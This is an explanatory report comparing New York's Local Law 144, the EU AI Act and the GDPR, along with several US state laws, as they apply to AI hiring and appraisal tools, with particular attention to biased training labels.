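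The ratio is also unreliable when the groups are small. If a tool selects three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audit reports and notices that New York City's law requires. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

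The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't "substantially assist" a decision. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that good, but employers with worse results had a reason to stop using the tool, decide that the law didn't cover it, or not publish the audit.

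The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The difference suggests that the city's reviews missed a lot, though fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law, because the violations are only potential and one company could account for several.

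The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Relying on complaints is a weak way to enforce the law. Applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's statement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. They can't complain about a missing notice if only that notice would have told them about the tool. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

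The penalties are also modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. They can add up, because each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, but only if the city finds the violation. An employer with a poor impact ratio might well prefer a small chance of a fine to publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in court.

### What the AI Act covers

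The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It permits "high-risk" systems but attaches duties to them. Annex III lists these systems. Point 4, on work, includes those meant to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", those used for decisions on "the promotion or termination of work-related contractual relationships", and those that "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. The Act therefore covers dismissal and appraisal, which Local Law 144 leaves out.

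The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, shows how broadly the Commission reads this. A tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and labels candidates "high fit" or "low fit" is classed as high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. Workday's Candidate Skills Match produces similar labels. In another example, a tutoring platform suspends and eventually deactivates tutors whose performance score stays below 4 out of 5. The Commission counts this as termination, whatever the tutors' contracts call it, because they can no longer get work.

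The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. In New York, by contrast, an employer can avoid an audit by giving a manager's opinion more weight than the tool's output.

The Act exempts some systems that have little influence on decisions, such as a program that schedules interviews or confirms that an applicant holds a professional licence. But a system that profiles people can't use these exemptions. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including performance at work, so a classifier that predicts an employee's rating would almost certainly count. A program that only gives employees private feedback on a voluntary training course falls outside point 4.

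A US or British company may have to follow the AI Act if it uses an AI tool to assess candidates based in the EU, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The firm adds that the Act protects freelancers and contractors as well as employees.

### What the developer must do with the ratings

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. For purchased software, the vendor is normally the provider and the employer is the deployer. If Keller's employer were in the EU and trained a classifier on its own appraisals, it would be both provider and deployer.

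*Article 10* in the European Commission's edition of the Act sets out how providers must manage their data. They must consider the data's origin and labelling, and what information the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures against any they find, and identify gaps. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that data sets "including the labels" should be as free of errors as possible.

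These duties apply to label bias. Keller's employer would have to state its assumption that a rating of 4 or 5 means good work, then examine whether managers gave those ratings fairly. It could compare ratings with tickets closed, look for differences in ratings between part-time and full-time staff under the same manager, or, as Benson and colleagues did at the retail chain, check whether women outperformed their earlier ratings. For a hiring classifier, the duty to identify data gaps would cover the missing outcomes of rejected applicants.

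Article 10 singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If a low prediction keeps Keller off the promotion list, she may get fewer important customers and then receive another 3. That 3 would go into next year's training data and make the classifier's prediction appear correct.

But the Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". A firm with no independent measure of output could argue that it looked for bias and found no way to confirm it. Article 10 doesn't prescribe a test or set a maximum gap between groups, so a lot will depend on the technical standards meant to fill in the details.

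Testing for bias also requires data on protected groups, which European employers often don't have. The amended Act lets providers use special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. They may do this only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. Deployers have similar permission but no duty to use it. Sex and age are not among the special categories, so employers face fewer obstacles to testing for bias by sex or age.

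### What the employer must do

*Article 26* in the European Commission's edition lists the employer's duties as a deployer. Several of them address problems at Houston, Workday and Meta.

| Duty | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Employees would know that a score exists, and so could ask about it |
| Tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them | Applicants rejected within an hour would at least know that a program was involved |
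| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | A manager who approves a list without being able to change it would not be enough |
| Ensure that input data are relevant and representative, where the employer controls them | An employer would have to question activity totals that count parental leave as inactivity |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | Complaints about wrong scores would require a response |
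| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | An investigator could check what the system produced |

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether an employer has met the oversight duty. The Act does not say how many minutes a director should spend on each employee, although a director with less than five would hardly have the "necessary support". Evidence on how strongly scores influence reviewers would help decide such a case. Six months of logs may also be too short for a dispute like Mobley's, in which he filed his first complaint in 2021 and the court will hear arguments in 2027.

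Under *Article 86* in the European Commission's edition, an employee can also ask for an explanation of a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and the employee considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". Keller could learn that the firm left her off the list because a classifier predicted "not high", and perhaps that her hours and last rating were the main reasons.

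The Houston teachers knew that decisions about them were based on low value-added scores, but they couldn't recalculate the scores. Article 86 doesn't clearly give Keller the data she would need to check the 0.31 either. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, which would require more detail than a list of factors.

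### Why the main rules start in December 2027

The high-risk rules for employment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

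European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A provider that meets a published standard is legally presumed to comply, so the delay leaves providers without the clearest way to show that their data are good enough.

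The postponement covers the classification of systems as high-risk, the data requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It doesn't change the start date of the right to an explanation, 2 August 2026. But that right depends on the system being high-risk, and the classification rules don't apply yet. If an employee demanded an explanation under Article 86 today, the employer would probably dispute whether the right has any effect before December 2027.

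Systems already in use may be exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system put into service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor can also keep selling new, unchanged copies of an older model. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Keller's private employer could launch its classifier in November 2027 and keep using it indefinitely. Retraining it on each year's ratings might count as a significant change, and employers and regulators will probably disagree about whether it does.

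Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer can't legally use AI to score employees' moods on video calls and add the scores to their appraisals.

### What employees can already use in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human review, state their view and contest the decision.

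The word "solely" is the main weakness, because an employer can say that a manager made the final choice, as Meta says its leaders did. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores applicants could be making the decision if recruiters nearly always follow the score. An employer whose managers often overrule the score would have a better defence.

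A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula doesn't meet that requirement, though explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might. Keller's employer could tell her, for instance, whether a 40-hour contract would have put her on the shortlist.

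If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The Houston teachers had no such procedure when SAS withheld its software. Both European rulings concerned credit, but the provisions they interpret also apply to employment.

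AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis of what the AI Act's right to an explanation adds to the one in the GDPR. The AI Act's right, set out in Article 86, mainly adds coverage of decisions that a person makes with the system's help, so an employer can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

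In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify when a contract requires a decision. The proposal came in a separate package from the AI Act amendments.

### State laws in the United States

California's civil rights regulations have applied the state's discrimination law to automated employment decisions since October 2025, and they require employers to keep related records for four years. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice and offer an opt-out when a system replaces human judgement in major employment decisions.

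Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Employers must also give notice when they use AI for these decisions, and they may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate replacing it, so employers there may need to check the current text.

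### Cost, box-ticking and gaps

The Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). That is €24 to €40 per employee for an employer with 1,000 staff, but about €630 to €1,060 per employee for a company of 38 people that builds its own classifier, like the one in the Jordanian study. A vendor can spread the cost over many customers, so the rules may push small employers towards ready-made tools trained on other companies' ratings.

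Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only gave the EU more time. One reply is that small employers don't need a classifier to decide promotions. At the Jordanian company, always guessing the most common rating would probably have been at least as accurate as naive Bayes. Such an employer would lose very little if a rule discouraged it from automating its decisions.

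The box-ticking objection is strongest against New York's law, because an employer can comply by publishing one set of ratios a year and ignoring them. Defenders can reply that the figures still help applicants, who usually can't get an employer's data before they sue. A judge has also let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. A published ratio of 0.67 would give an applicant's lawyer initial evidence of a disparity. But the figures help only if employers publish them, and few of the employers in *Null Compliance* did.

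The AI Act may also produce a lot of paperwork. Providers of employment systems will mostly assess their own compliance, since among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the Act requires outside certification only for some biometric systems. But authorities that enforce discrimination law will be able to request the documents, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These are much stronger reasons to take an assessment seriously than New York's penalties.

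Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that the Act treats an appraisal system too much like a product with safety defects, and so doesn't adequately address the unequal power between employers and workers. An employee who receives an explanation may be afraid to dispute it with the person who decides their pay. The Act allows EU countries to adopt rules more favourable to workers and to encourage collective agreements (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Unions could use such agreements to negotiate access to the data or a right to appeal, but workers in countries without strong unions would benefit less.

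### Which rules reach biased labels

The audits required by Local Law 144 can't detect label bias, even with better enforcement. An auditor could calculate every impact ratio correctly without learning that the tool was trained on managers' ratings. Adding error rates to the audit wouldn't help much, because the auditor would normally calculate them from the same ratings.

The GDPR addresses the problem only indirectly. An explanation might reveal that an old rating lowered Keller's score, and she could then dispute that rating. But she sees only her own case, and detecting a gap of a few tenths of a point between women and men requires comparing hundreds of employees.

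Article 10 of the AI Act is the only provision discussed here that expressly requires a developer to examine the labels. The duty falls on the organisation that has the data and applies before anyone is scored. Its effect will depend on what regulators accept as an examination. If a provider only has to report that its classifier is equally accurate for women and men, a classifier that perfectly copies biased ratings will pass. To detect the bias, regulators would have to ask for evidence from outside the ratings, such as sales, work samples or a second assessment by someone who hasn't seen the first.
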